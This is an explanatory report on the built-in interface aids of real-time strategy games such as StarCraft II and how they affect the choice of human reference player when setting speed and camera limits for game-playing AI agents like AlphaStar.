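# Built-in interface aids in real-time strategy games and the limits set on AI players

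## The aids players have and the limits agents are given

Real-time strategy games are war games in which all players act at once, in real time. Each player gathers resources, spends them on buildings and an army, and tries to destroy the other side. One person may have to direct more than a hundred units, so the games include interface aids, such as keys that select a whole army or settings that let a unit use an ability without a new order each time. Researchers have also built AI agents that play these games against people. Because a program can issue orders far faster than a person can, some researchers limit how often the agent may act and how much of the map it may see at once. These limits are meant to hold the agent to what a human can do, which depends a good deal on the aids.

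### How the game works

StarCraft II, which Blizzard Entertainment released in 2010, is the usual example because AI researchers settled on the StarCraft series as their main test in this genre. In the standard competitive form, two players each command one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), and each race has its own units and buildings. A player begins with a small base and eight workers, down from twelve before a 2026 patch, according to Blizzard's *StarCraft II 5.0.16 Patch Notes*. The workers carry minerals and gas to the base, and the player spends these on more workers, buildings that produce soldiers, and research that improves the soldiers. A player who loses every building loses the game. Most games take around ten minutes, though some run to an hour.

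Players call running the economy and production "macro" and controlling individual units in a fight "micro". The same player has to do both, so someone who spends ten seconds pulling wounded soldiers out of a battle is not ordering replacements during that time, and the minerals for them sit unused.

A fog of war covers everything beyond the sight range of a player's units and buildings. In *Game Guide*, Blizzard's instructions for players, Nebu distinguishes dark areas, which the player has never explored, from greyed-out areas, where the player can still see the terrain and known buildings but not enemy troop movements or new buildings. Players therefore send out scouts, and much of any plan is guesswork.

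The screen also limits what a player can see. It shows only a small part of the map in detail, and the player has to move the view to see the rest. A minimap in the corner shows the whole map, which is enough to notice that something is coming but seldom enough to deal with it. This limit is separate from the fog, so a program can respect the fog and still receive at once everything that all its units can see.

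### What the player presses

The simplest aid is the hotkey, a key that issues a command or makes a selection without a click on an on-screen button. Every unit command in StarCraft II has one. To order an attack with the mouse alone, a player selects some soldiers, moves the pointer to a panel of buttons, clicks Attack, moves the pointer back and clicks on the ground. With the hotkey, the player presses A and clicks on the ground, without moving the pointer to the panel and back. Liquipedia's *StarCraft Portal*, part of a player-written encyclopedia, describes such shortcuts in the original StarCraft as "a mechanical aid" that is most helpful for orders that need a click on the map afterwards.

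A control group is a set of units or buildings that a player can select with one number key. To create one, the player selects the units, holds Ctrl and presses a number, such as 1. Pressing 1 then selects them again wherever they are, and pressing it twice quickly also centres the view on them. Shift plus the number adds more units to the group. Nebu's *Game Guide* gives the example of a Zerg player who has put every hatchery (the building that Zerg units come from) into one group. That player can produce units from hatcheries all over the map and send those units to one meeting place while the screen stays on a battle elsewhere.

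A control group's number key recalls only a selection the player stored beforehand. To pick the three wounded soldiers out of thirty, the player still has to find them on the screen and click them.

Other keys move the view, which helps players cope with seeing only one screen of the map at a time. A player can save a location under a function key and jump back to it, cycle through all bases with Backspace, or press the space bar to go to the location of the latest warning, such as an attack on a base.

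Some aids go further and automate repetitive actions. A player who holds Shift while giving orders queues them, and the unit carries them out in sequence. For example, a player can tell a worker to put up a building and then return to the minerals. Without the second order, the worker would stand idle after finishing the building until somebody noticed. The game limits the length of the queue.

A rally point is a destination for every unit a building produces. The player sets it once, by selecting the building and right-clicking on a spot, and new units then walk there. Nebu explains that new soldiers will board a transport if the rally point is on one, and will gather around a particular unit if the player has chosen it. New workers whose rally point is on a mineral patch start mining without any further order.

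Autocast is a setting that makes a unit use an ability automatically whenever the ability's conditions are met. The player turns it on by right-clicking the ability's button. Nebu lists only a few autocast abilities in *Game Guide*. Medivacs, the Terran flying ambulances, heal nearby soldiers automatically by default, but Terran workers repair damaged machines automatically only after the player turns autocast on.

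Queues, rally points and autocast are standing orders, which the player gives once and the game keeps carrying out. They save the player from performing each action, whereas hotkeys and control groups only make actions quicker to perform.

In practice players combine the two. Game Informer's *StarCraft II* (2010), a beginner's article from the week of the game's release, recommends storing the main Terran base under the 4 key and setting its rally point on a mineral patch. After that, training a worker takes two key presses, 4 and then S, and the worker starts mining by itself. Without these aids, a player watching the army at the front has to click on the minimap to bring the base into view, click on the base, and click on the button that trains a worker. When the worker appears some seconds later, it stands idle until the player clicks on the minimap again, clicks on the worker and right-clicks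 on the minerals. That makes six inputs instead of two, not counting the trips back to the army, and a player repeats this dozens of times in a game.

Blizzard is still changing the aids. The patch that cut the number of starting workers reached the public test servers in late May 2026, as PC Gamer's *StarCraft 2 development ended 6 years ago* reported, and has since gone live. It turned on automatic repair by default for the MULE, a temporary Terran mining robot. It also changed creep tumors, small growths that plant further tumors to spread the Zerg's living carpet across the map. When a tumor in a control group plants a new one, the new tumor now takes its place in the group, so the player doesn't have to find it and add it by hand. As a result, a player who uses every aid in 2026 gets slightly more help from the game than one who used every aid in 2019, when the best-known limits on an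 AI player were finalized.

### Measuring speed, and limiting it

Players measure speed in actions per minute (APM), which in StarCraft II is the number of clicks and commands a player makes in a minute. Effective actions per minute (EPM) excludes the actions the game judges to have no effect. The game has displayed both since 2012, according to Blizzard's *Patch 1.4.3 Now Live*. In Blizzplanet's *Situation Report*, the designer David Kim explained that the game keeps both counts because professionals wanted to show how fast their hands move, including redundant clicks, and other players wanted to know how efficient they were. Professionals reach several hundred APM. Neither count rises while a standing order is being carried out, because the player issued the order only once. The numbers can't be compared across games because, as Liquipedia's *Actions per Minute* notes, there is no standard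 way to calculate them.

A rate cap limits how many actions an agent may take in a given stretch of time. The best-known one allowed 22 actions in any five seconds. A camera limit gives the agent full information or full control only within a screen-sized view that it has to move, so the agent must also learn to move the view well. *Two-Bridge* (2026), a StarCraft II benchmark, avoided this complication in one of its pilots by fixing the camera to the agent's own units, so that the agent had to work out only what to do, not where to look.

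Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) give the fullest reason for limiting programs in this way in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They argue that Blizzard designed the game around human reaction time and speed, and that removing those constraints changes the nature of the game. For example, a cheap soldier is weak in human hands because nobody can steer forty of them separately and dodge every shot. A program without a cap can, which might make the same soldier formidable.

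Players also exploit limited attention by attacking in two places at once, since the defender can look at only one. The tactic is much less effective against an opponent that watches the whole map. Grzegorz Komincz, a Polish professional who plays as MaNa, said after losing to an AI agent that he had realised how much his play relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions.

The main worry about giving a program inhuman speed or a view of the whole map is that, if it won, nobody could tell how much of the victory came from good decisions. Vinyals and colleagues note that the most successful earlier StarCraft programs executed tens of thousands of actions per minute or viewed the entire map at once, and that none had ever beaten a professional. Inhuman speed evidently isn't enough to win. They concede that "there is no universally accepted notion of fairness" in real-time matches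 between humans and computers, which leaves open how tight the limits should be. They set their match conditions after consulting professional players and Blizzard employees.

### AlphaStar

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, trained AlphaStar first on records of human games and then by having versions of the agent play each other. In December 2018 it beat two professionals by five games to none each, first TLO (Dario Wünsch), who was not playing his professional race, and then MaNa, on 19 December. In those ten games it had no camera limit and a looser rate cap than it had later. DeepMind's announcement *AlphaStar* (2019), which made the results public on 24 January, also reported an exhibition match in which MaNa beat a prototype that had to move a camera and had trained for only seven days. DeepMind then tightened the rate cap, kept the camera limit and entered new versions anonymously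 against ordinary ranked players on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service. On 30 October 2019 DeepMind's second announcement, also called *AlphaStar* (2019), reported that the agent had reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active players.

Those matches are seven or eight years old, but people still propose similar limits. In November 2025 Elon Musk said that he wanted his company's model Grok 5 to play the best human team in League of Legends, a team game from a neighbouring genre. According to Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025), the model would see the game only through a camera, and its reaction time and click rate would be held to average human levels. Some current StarCraft work doesn't need limits based on human ability, because no person plays in the matches. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026)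 gives language models an hour each to write a program that plays the original StarCraft, then scores that program against other programs.

### Whose speed?

"Average human capabilities" are hard to define within a match, because two people with the same input speed can get different amounts done depending on which interface aids they use. In StarCraft II, a player making 120 inputs a minute could order sixty workers in that time and have them all mining, if the base is on a control group and the rally point is on the minerals. A player who has to click on everything could manage only twenty at the same speed. The difficulty is less apparent in League of Legends, where each player controls mainly a single character and has little use for a key that selects an army.

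Beginners rarely use control groups, but experts nearly always do, so an agent meant to face experts should presumably be measured against people who use them too. But an agent like AlphaStar has no keyboard, so it can't run out of keys to assign to groups. It receives its units as a list of data, and in a single action it can select any set of them, wherever they are, and give that set a command and a target. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that humans can do this only "less flexibly using control groups". The aids exist to make up for slow hands and a small screen, and it isn't obvious that an agent with neither should get a limit that already includes their help.

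A limit on an agent needs a reference player, the human whose abilities the limit is based on. That player either uses the game's built-in aids (an aided reference) or plays without them (an unaided reference). Anyone who caps an agent at "human speed" has to say which reference they mean.

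## Choosing the player on whom the limit is modelled

A limit modelled on a player with interface aids can be quite different from one modelled on a player without them. Suppose a player makes 300 inputs a minute and spends all of them sending groups of soldiers around the map. With control groups, each order takes two inputs, a number key to select the soldiers and a right-click on the minimap to send them off, so the player can give 150 orders a minute. Without control groups, each order takes three inputs, because the player has to click on the minimap to bring the soldiers into view, drag a box around them and then right-click on the destination. At the same input rate, the player can give only 100 orders a minute.

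An agent like AlphaStar issues each of these orders in one action. Its rate cap would be 150 actions a minute if modelled on a player with interface aids, and 100 if modelled on a player without them. If the cap were instead set at the aided player's 300 inputs a minute, the agent could issue twice as many orders as that player. The choice of player also affects the camera limit, because control groups let a player command soldiers who are off the screen without first moving the camera to them.

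Real games mix many kinds of order, so the ratios are never this simple. Very few people have argued about the choice directly. David Choi, who worked on AlphaStar's interface, wrote in his 2020 master's thesis, *AlphaStar: Considerations and Human-like Constraints for Deep Learning Game Interfaces*, that he knew of no standalone work on interfaces and human-like constraints for such agents. Most researchers have written about fairness or speed in general, and applying their arguments to the aids takes some inference.

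### What the limit is for

People tend to call the whole subject "fairness", but a limit can serve several aims, and these favour different reference players.

One aim of limiting an agent is to learn whether it makes better decisions than people do. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, argues that everyone already knows computers are faster, so an agent that wins by speed, or by keeping track of more things at once, is less interesting than one that decides better. Korzekwa suggests finding the lowest action rate at which a professional still wins, since that shows the rate is enough. Liu (2021), in *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, separates the mechanical part of the game from the intellectual part and doubts that an agent's mechanical ability can be matched exactly to a human's. Liu therefore recommends making the agent mechanically weaker than humans,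 so that it has to win with cleverer tactics.

The unaided reference is attractive for this aim because it is low. If an agent with 100 orders a minute beats a person who has 150, the number of orders can't be the reason, though accuracy still could be. A loss is much harder to interpret, since an agent with a better plan might lose because it couldn't issue enough orders to keep its production going. One commenter in the online debate about AlphaStar also doubted that there is much strategy to isolate. If most professional games are decided by who controls the key battles better, a slow agent may have few deep strategies left to find.

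If the aim is to give a human opponent a fair match, the natural choice is to model the AI's limit on a player who has control groups, as the opponent does. Modelling it on a player without them would give the human a head start. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) roughly defines a contest as unfair if circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favour one side. Chess would be unfair if players got better pieces for lifting heavier weights, but strength is an accepted advantage in weightlifting. Hand speed likewise seems to be an accepted advantage in StarCraft, since tournaments don't handicap fast players.

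Canaan and colleagues list seven respects in which a match between a human and a machine can be unfair, and two of them concern the interface. Input fairness means both sides receive the same information in the same form. Output fairness means both can act in the same ways, with the same speed and precision. OpenAI Five, an agent that played the team game Dota 2, had neither. It received the health of every unit in sight at once, whereas a person has to click on the units one by one. It could also specify an ability and a target directly, whereas a person needs key presses and imprecise mouse movements. The other five are experience, knowledge about the game, computing power, psychology (machines don't get tired or frightened) and common sense, which usually favours humans.

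All of these are matters of degree, and Canaan and colleagues conclude that complete fairness would require a system essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human, with a human's experiences. They don't think this makes matches between humans and AI players worthless, but whoever sets the limits has to decide which differences to remove and which to accept. Vinyals and colleagues faced that choice with no accepted notion of fairness to go by, and consulted professional players and Blizzard.

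Volz and Naujoks (2020), in *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*, think matches against humans produce few interpretable results, and they ask researchers to report the problem, the complexity of the AI and how they collected the results. A description of the reference player would fit in such a report, since without it readers can't tell what "human speed" meant.

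Choi is concerned with whether researchers are still studying the right game. In the outline of his thesis, he calls fairness "an important proxy for researching the correct problems". He argues that changes to how humans interact with a game distort the game and can shift attention away from what made it interesting to AI researchers. For example, chess becomes a much simpler problem of brute-force search if there are no time limits, and an exercise in making a program run fast, with hardly any room for planning, if the limit is one microsecond.

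Those two examples go wrong in opposite directions, and a limit on an AI player can too. An agent that can steer forty soldiers separately is playing something other than StarCraft. So is an agent allowed fewer orders than any serious player, because it would have to avoid armies and strategies that ordinary players manage with a few keys. Control groups differ from chess clocks, but if the aim is to keep the game as designed, it seems better to model the limit on a player who uses the aids.

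Other researchers want agents to do only what people can do, for instance so that computer opponents seem human. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that agents without biological limits often develop behaviour that scores well but looks artificial. Modelling limits on people is difficult because, as Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025) point out in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, children, elderly people, amateurs and professionals all play differently. They cite research on a shooter in which skill separated playing patterns more than any other factor.

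For this aim, the limit should be modelled on whichever player the agent should resemble. A convincing beginner would hardly use control groups, while a convincing expert would have to use them constantly and visibly. Korzekwa describes how Lowko, a Dutch player and commentator, beat an anonymous opponent on Battle.net in 2019 and then watched the recording. It showed several oddities, most notably that the opponent had used no control groups, and Lowko concluded that he had been playing AlphaStar.

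### Crediting the aids

The best argument for a reference player who has the interface aids is that the aids are part of the game. Everyone who plays the agent on Battle.net has them, and they are free and allowed. If Blizzard built StarCraft II around human limits, as Vinyals and colleagues argue, those humans had hotkeys and control groups. By extension, if the designers assumed that a Zerg player could select six hatcheries with one key, a player without that key is less capable than the design assumes.

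Canaan and colleagues discuss an idea from philosophy that supports the same conclusion. On the extended-mind view, which they take from Andy Clark and David Chalmers, it makes little difference to a system's cognitive abilities whether a resource is inside or outside the system. A chess player's notes, or a spare board for trying out moves, would then count as part of the player's thinking. Their examples are from board games, but a control group seems to fit too, since it is a small external memory of which units belong together. On this view, the player to measure is a person together with their keyboard.

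They also show that the idea can be taken too far. If any outside resource can be part of the player, so can a complete game-playing program, and a "human" could compete against an AI by letting the same AI choose every move. Taking resources away from the machine can also go too far, because anything a computer does can be described as mere calculation, and then no victory by a machine would count.

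The argument therefore needs a limit on which resources count, and the obvious one is whatever comes with the game. Tournament organisers already apply a similar limit. Canaan and colleagues cite an article on the technology site Motherboard reporting that organisers had disqualified people for using mice with programmable macros, which play back a series of inputs at the press of one button. The article criticised OpenAI Five for playing like "an entire team with programmable mice and telepathy".

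The fact that human players have control groups doesn't justify letting AlphaStar select units freely, because an aid justifies only what the aid itself does. A control group recalls only a stored selection, and a keyboard has ten number keys. Thirty soldiers can form 2^30 − 1 different groups, which is more than a billion, and a player can have ten of them ready, whereas AlphaStar can select any of them.

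Vinyals and colleagues reply that the agent doesn't seem to exploit its extra abilities in practice, and they attribute this to its training on human games. They cite TLO, the professional who lost to the first version and then advised the team. He found the later version's control excellent and precise but not superhuman, and called the agent "better in some aspects than humans and then also worse in others". TLO knows the game far better than most critics do, but he is also a co-author of the paper.

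Liu studied 90 recordings of the agent's games and was less reassured. In one, zerglings (small, fast Zerg attackers) ran in among AlphaStar's workers. Liu thinks a sensible human would have pulled all the workers away, because the units overlapped too closely to click on the right one easily. AlphaStar fought back, withdrew the injured workers individually, and lost none of them. Its success was partly due to accuracy rather than freedom to select any unit, but no arrangement of control groups would have let a person do the same.

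Even if Vinyals and colleagues are right about AlphaStar, they are describing how one agent behaved after learning from people. An agent that learned without human games might use every ability it had. DeepMind announced in October 2019 that AlphaStar now had the "same kind of constraints that humans play under". That is fair about the kind of constraint, but modelling the limit on a player who uses the built-in aids supports a tighter rule than AlphaStar's.

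### Assuming no aids

The opposite position is that the agent's limit shouldn't be raised to reflect the aids, because they exist to make up for human limits that the agent doesn't have. Liu says that AI already has the advantage in the mechanical part of the game, but doesn't apply this point to the aids. The rest of the argument is this report's reconstruction. If the agent's interface already does what the aids do, raising its limit to reflect them gives it the same benefit twice.

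Whether the agent benefits twice depends on how the limit is set. Half of the aided player's 300 inputs are presses of number keys, which the agent never has to make. With a cap of 300 actions, it could issue 150 more orders than its opponent, so it does benefit twice. With a cap of 150, it gets as many orders as its opponent and gains nothing more from the opponent's control groups. The objection is therefore a good one against a cap copied from raw input counts, but much weaker against a cap that accounts for those key presses.

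The human reaches 150 orders only with groups stored in advance, while the agent reaches it with any groups it likes. A supporter of the unaided reference could object to this difference, but it results from free selection, and lowering the cap to 100 would not remove it. The agent could still pick three wounded soldiers out of thirty as easily as any other group, though less often.

An unaided player is also hard to define. Without hotkeys, control groups, rally points, queues and autocast, a player can still drag a box to select thirty soldiers at once. The soldiers still find their own way around a cliff and open fire when an enemy comes within range, and workers keep travelling between the base and the minerals without further orders. Some of these aids save more inputs than any hotkey does, and nobody can play without help of this sort, because every command reaches the game through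 a designed interface. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a later study of agents trained on recorded games, treats the agent's choice of units from its list as equivalent to a selection in the standard interface. If the two are equivalent, it isn't obvious why selection by mouse should count as the neutral case.

Looking for a more basic level doesn't help much. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* imagined agreeing on a fair action rate and then objecting that the agent clicks with perfect precision. If the agent were given a virtual mouse, the next objection would be that human eyes can't take in the whole screen at once. Canaan and colleagues take the argument further. They note that an agent that plays from the pixels on the screen still lacks the blind spots and poor peripheral vision of a human eye. Someone could even insist on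 a robotic arm at a real keyboard, though Canaan and colleagues think this would distract researchers from the problems of the game. "Unaided" is clear only relative to a list of the features that the reference player must do without.

Even with a list, somebody would have to find out how fast an unaided expert is, and there are hardly any to measure. Beginners are no substitute, because they are slow for other reasons as well. Researchers could pay professionals to play without their number keys, but the professionals would be bad at it at first, and it isn't clear how long they should practise before being measured. A simpler way to set a low limit is to take an aided player's rate and cut it by a stated amount. This also fits Liu's suggestion that researchers make the restrictions adjustable.

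### Crediting only the aids that the agent operates

A middle position is that an agent may use an aid if it operates it as a player does. To use a control group, the agent would have to select the units, store them under a number, and use an action to recall them each time. Nobody would then need to decide how much a control group is worth. An agent that had prepared its groups would get 150 orders out of 300 inputs, like a well-prepared human. If it wanted the three wounded soldiers, it would have to click on them. The agent would also lose the double benefit, because it would use some of its inputs on number keys.

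The rule changes little for standing orders. A rally point works the same way for an agent as for a person, so those who credit the aids and those who insist that the agent operate them agree. Only a strict supporter of the unaided reference player would have to forbid the agent a command that its opponent can use.

Researchers have tried versions of this rule. *StarCraft II: A New Challenge for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced the research interface for the game, which was meant to mimic the human controls closely, although it merged some sequences of three presses into one action. According to *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021), two of the interfaces in that software allow only commands available to a human, while the raw interface, which lists units as data, lets a program select any subset of them anywhere on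 the map. *GameWorld* (2026) compared the same model's play on a Mario game using raw keyboard and mouse control and using higher-level actions, to show what difference the controls alone make.

The rule suits the aim of human-like conduct particularly well, since an agent that used control groups would not have stood out to Lowko in the same way. It also has a stopping point, which the unaided reference lacks. It covers every key press and click the game registers, but not the player's eyes or muscles, which the game cannot observe, so its scope is at least clear.

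The same procedure can be much harder for a person than for a program. A person has to remember in the middle of a battle that the medivacs are in control group 3, and sometimes presses 4 by mistake. A program doesn't forget, and it could store a new group just before it needed one, as often as its rate cap allowed. Świechowski and Ślęzak list memory and the ability to multitask among the human constraints that are difficult to simulate, and making an agent press keys simulates neither. Requiring key presses therefore makes an agent more like an aided human, but not equivalent to one.

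Human-style controls can also make research harder. In a small test of Liu's, an agent with these controls made no visible progress on a task that an agent with the raw interface could learn. Choi wants an interface to be human-like, expressive enough to capture the game's complexities, and suitable for deep learning. These requirements can conflict. A team that wants to study strategy may reasonably accept a raw interface with restrictions on selection if the alternative is an agent that can't play.

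### Parity or interesting play

All three positions assume that the limit should resemble some human's, which one commenter questioned in the online debate about AlphaStar. Matching human limits exactly takes an enormous amount of analysis, and the commenter thought it better to use any restriction that pushes the agent towards strategies that are satisfying to watch and interesting to study, so that nobody would have to choose a reference player. The commenter suggested a signal delay of 400 to 500 milliseconds, about four times the 110 milliseconds that AlphaStar needed to turn an observation into an action. Fast, precise clicking is much less useful when orders arrive half a second late, so the agent would have to plan further ahead.

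Some evidence suggests that a restriction can improve an agent's strategy. When Vinyals and colleagues loosened the rate cap in a simplified training setup, the agent became weaker. They suggest that it may have focused more on refining its control of units than on learning diverse strategies. Tightening the cap a lot also made the agent weaker.

Other commenters objected that StarCraft's interesting strategies came from players rather than designers. Players found many of them by exploiting every advantage they could, and the designers stepped in when the result was dull. An agent that may not look for its own advantages plays under a different rule from its human opponents. Haomiao Huang, whom Canaan and colleagues cite, makes a related defence of AlphaStar's unit control, arguing that the research should eventually help with real-world problems, where it is good for an agent to find a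 strategy that makes the most of its strengths.

The delay also wouldn't, on its own, stop an agent from directing sixty workers and five battles in the same second, and a person who lost to such an agent could fairly complain. It might work well for exhibition games or for a search for new strategies. But anyone who claims that an agent has outplayed people at StarCraft still has to specify which people and which keys they used.

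## Listing the aids and deciding which are part of the game

Anyone who models an AI player's limits on a human player needs a list of the game's aids, because the list defines what an aided reference player has and an unaided one lacks. Most entries come from the game's hotkey and settings menus and from the buttons that appear when a player selects a unit. Some aids have no button, such as what players call smartcasting in StarCraft II. When a player selects six spellcasters and orders a spell, only one casts it, as Liquipedia's *Micro (StarCraft)* explains. In the original StarCraft, all six cast the spell at the same target, so the player had to select one by hand. Smartcasting is easy to leave off the list because nobody has to switch it on.

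The entries can be sorted quickly by whether they would keep working if the player let go of the keyboard and mouse. Standing orders such as rally points, queues and autocast would, while hotkeys, control groups and smartcasting would not. Programmable mice, macros and scripts come from outside the game, but some of them would keep working too. These outside aids are the ones the player would lose by moving to a tournament computer with a plain keyboard and mouse.

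The list should also include the version of the game, since patches change the aids, and whether the agent has the same command in its own interface. For standing orders in particular, access to the command can matter more than the rate cap.

### What a rally point saves

A player with five buildings, each finishing a soldier every 20 seconds, gets 75 soldiers in five minutes and wants them all at the front. If the buildings share a control group, the player can set a rally point with two inputs, pressing the group's number and right-clicking the front on the minimap, and every new soldier walks there. Without a rally point, the player has to select each soldier and then send it to the front, which takes 150 inputs, or 30 a minute for as long as production lasts.

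A sensible player without rally points would send the soldiers in batches. If the five buildings finish at the same time and stand close together, dragging one box can select all five soldiers, and 15 batches take 30 inputs. That is still 15 times as many as with the rally point, and the player also has to look back at the base every 20 seconds.

An agent like AlphaStar needs one action to set the rally point, and would need 75 to send the soldiers individually. Once the rally point is set, the game moves the soldiers without further actions from the agent, so a rate cap counts only the first action. The agent benefits in this way whether or not the person who set the cap intended it to.

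This is awkward for anyone who favours the unaided reference. Suppose a researcher measures a player who has no rally points and sends the 75 soldiers individually, at 15 orders a minute, and then allows the agent the same total number of orders as this player. The agent sets one rally point and can use nearly all of those 15 orders a minute in the battle. Lowering the cap by 15 would correct for this example, but the right correction changes whenever the agent adds or loses a building. To hold the agent to what an unaided player can do, the researcher would have to remove rally points, queues and autocast from its interface.

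### From Brood War to StarCraft II

Which aids count as built in depends on the game and its date. Blizzard's first Warcraft, from 1994, let a player select only four units at a time, because its developers wanted players to think about where their soldiers went instead of sending them in as a mob. StarCraft: Brood War, the 1998 expansion to StarCraft, lets a player select up to twelve units but only one building. StarCraft II has no practical limit on either.

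A Brood War player needs four control groups to send 48 zerglings into an attack, and each group takes a number key, the A key and a click, or twelve inputs in all. A StarCraft II player needs three inputs. Brood War players must also order each new worker to mine. They can set a base's rally point on a mineral patch, but the worker walks there and stops. In StarCraft II, it starts mining by itself, which players call automatic mining or automining.

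Many Brood War players objected when they learned in 2007 that StarCraft II would have automatic mining and multiple building selection, which lets a player put several buildings in one control group. *competitive play issues* (2007), a long thread on the players' forum TL.net, includes arguments from both sides. One player, LonelyMargarita, argued that a professional sport needs skills that nobody can fully master, and that easier production would make it unlikely that anyone would stand out as the Korean champions Boxer and iloveoov had. LonelyMargarita also argued that luck would decide more games as the gap in skill narrowed. Another player compared the aids to a speed limit in a running race, imposed because the slower runners can't keep up.

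On the other side, a player called 1esu imagined a version of Go in which you have to win a round of rock-paper-scissors before you may place a stone. Dropping that rule would make the game easier to learn but would hardly ruin it. 1esu divided macro into six parts, including timing new bases and choosing units to counter the enemy's army, and thought multiple building selection would make only one of the six easier, namely giving production orders to buildings. Others replied to LonelyMargarita that a faster player would always find more to do. One player thought the old interface made people careless with their armies, since late in the game it was more worthwhile to rebuild ten lost soldiers than to keep them alive.

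The argument that fast players would find other uses for their speed seems mostly right, judging by the APM of StarCraft II professionals. Both sides of the thread agreed that the aids change which abilities decide a game, which is the most important point for setting a limit. An agent held to human speed would face a different test in Brood War than in StarCraft II.

Subtracting the inputs that the new aids save doesn't convert one game's rate into the other's. In GameStar's *Starcraft 2*, an interview from before the game's release, lead designer Dustin Browder said he didn't know whether players would click more or less than before. Automatic mining and multiple building selection meant fewer clicks, he said, but the new unit abilities and economy meant more, and Blizzard hadn't done a study.

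Browder also explained where Blizzard had stopped automating. He thought it was fine to automate sending new workers to the minerals, because the task is the same every time and so isn't an interesting choice. Deciding how much of production to automate was harder. In the first test version, a player could select the larvae (the grubs that Zerg units grow from) at nine hatcheries, press Z once, and turn them all into zerglings. This was convenient but led to bad decisions, because it made a mixed army of zerglings and other units very difficult to build. Blizzard changed the rule so that players could still select all the larvae together but had to choose a unit for each one.

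Terran production went through similar versions. In 2008 Kevin Yu, Blizzard's community manager for the game, told Shacknews' *StarCraft 2 Update* that a player with three barracks in a control group would have to press M three times to get three marines. Blizzard had also tried making players press Tab to move from one building to the next. If the barracks are on the 4 key, three marines take two presses when one M orders a marine from every barracks, four in the compromise Yu described, and six with Tab. A Brood War player with each barracks on its own number key also needs six. "Multiple building selection" is therefore too vague for the list, and the entry needs to specify what one press does.

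### Games that automate more

Some recent games automate much more than StarCraft II does. In Age of Mythology: Retold, a 2024 remake of an older strategy game, a player can choose a setting that makes every town centre train workers continuously. According to Age of Empires' *Villager autoqueue and autotrain settings*, the setting can be active from the first second of every multiplayer match and apply to each new town centre, so the player trains workers without pressing anything. *How to Use Villager Priority in AoM Retold*, a fan's guide, describes a menu where the player sets priorities for food, wood and gold, and the game assigns workers accordingly.

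Players had much the same argument over this game as in 2007. *[poll] auto-queue*, on the publisher's forum, offered three answers. The first was in favour of automatic training, on the grounds that it makes the game easier to learn. The second was against it, on the grounds that it takes skill to keep training workers while fighting off an attack. The third was a compromise that would allow it everywhere except in ranked games, though the poll's author noted that players who had got used to the aid would then find it harder to move on to ranked play.

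Stormgate adds new soldiers to control groups automatically. After the patch described in Frost Giant's *Stormgate Early Access 0.3.0 Patch Notes* (2025), every new soldier joins a default group that the player can select with the space bar, and players can choose which group each type of unit joins. StarCraft II players have to keep adding new soldiers by hand. Control groups shorten an input in both games, but in Stormgate their membership is also a standing order, so the list would need a separate entry for each function.

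Stormgate also has BuddyBot, a built-in helper. According to PC Gamer, it can manage workers, production buildings and army production to whatever extent the player wants, so much of macro can run without the player. In April 2026 PC Gamer reported that the game was about to lose its online modes but keep its campaign and other solo modes.

In Beyond All Reason, a free volunteer-developed game, a factory can repeat its production queue until the player tells it to stop (Beyond All Reason, *Repeat*). A unit can also repeat a sequence of orders, such as building, moving and repairing (Beyond All Reason, *Queue*). With three inputs, a player can select a factory, order one soldier and switch on Repeat, and the factory then keeps producing soldiers for as long as resources last.

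The table adds the inputs needed to order the 75 soldiers from the earlier example, assuming the player doesn't order any in advance. The Brood War player has each building on its own number key and presses two keys for every soldier. The StarCraft II player presses one number key and then the soldier's key five times, and does this 15 times. The Beyond All Reason player sets up each factory once. The counts for Brood War and Beyond All Reason are based on the player setting rally points one building at a time.

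| Game | Inputs to order 75 soldiers | Inputs to set rally points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft: Brood War | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| StarCraft II | 90 | 2 | 92 |
| Beyond All Reason | 15 | 10 | 25 |

All three players use every aid they have and get the same army to the same place. "A player who uses the built-in aids" therefore describes three quite different people, so anyone setting a cap has to specify the game as well.

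Players of Beyond All Reason write small add-ons, called widgets, and some of these become ordinary features of the game. *New QoL Feature Arrives + Spotlight on a Few Older Widgets* (SuperKitowiec, 2025) describes one by a player called hihoman23 that lets people set a minimum number for each type of unit. The factory then orders more of any type that is below its minimum, starting with the one furthest below by percentage. Another addition lets the player click on one enemy unit to make the selected units automatically target every enemy of that type that comes into range. In StarCraft II, an add-on that picked targets like this would be cheating.

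Several of these aids make small decisions, whereas a rally point only carries out a decision the player has already made. Browder's reason for automating mining was that the player's intention was clear "nine out of ten times". It is much harder to know in advance how many workers should gather gold, or which building should come next. If a limit is meant to test whether an agent makes better decisions than people do, aids like BuddyBot need more care than rally points, because an agent that used BuddyBot might owe part of a win to Frost Giant's programmers. The simplest solution is to turn such aids off for both sides and report that they were off.

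### Macros and key repeat

If an aided reference player may use whatever comes with the game, macros seem to be excluded. Most organisers agree, but the rules are not entirely clear. Blizzard can immediately and permanently ban an account for serious violations, which include cheats and bots. In *I have the Corsair K70 RGB MK.2 keyboard and Logitech G502 mouse*, a thread on Blizzard's forum, a player asked whether macros were allowed, and another looked up the cheating section of the licence agreement, which Blizzard last revised on 21 March 2024. As quoted there, the section covers hardware or software "methods not expressly authorized by Blizzard" that give an advantage over players who don't use them. It mentions hacks, bots and bug exploits but not macros, so the second player thought the answer was unclear.

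Read literally, the clause would cover macros, but it might also cover a very good mouse. Tournament organisers have been more specific. Assembly's *ASUS ROG Online 2020 Starcraft II Tournament Rules* (2020) forbade macro functions on keyboards and mice, and external programs that perform actions in the game. The rules allowed one game command for each click or key press, but added in brackets that "rapid fire is allowed".

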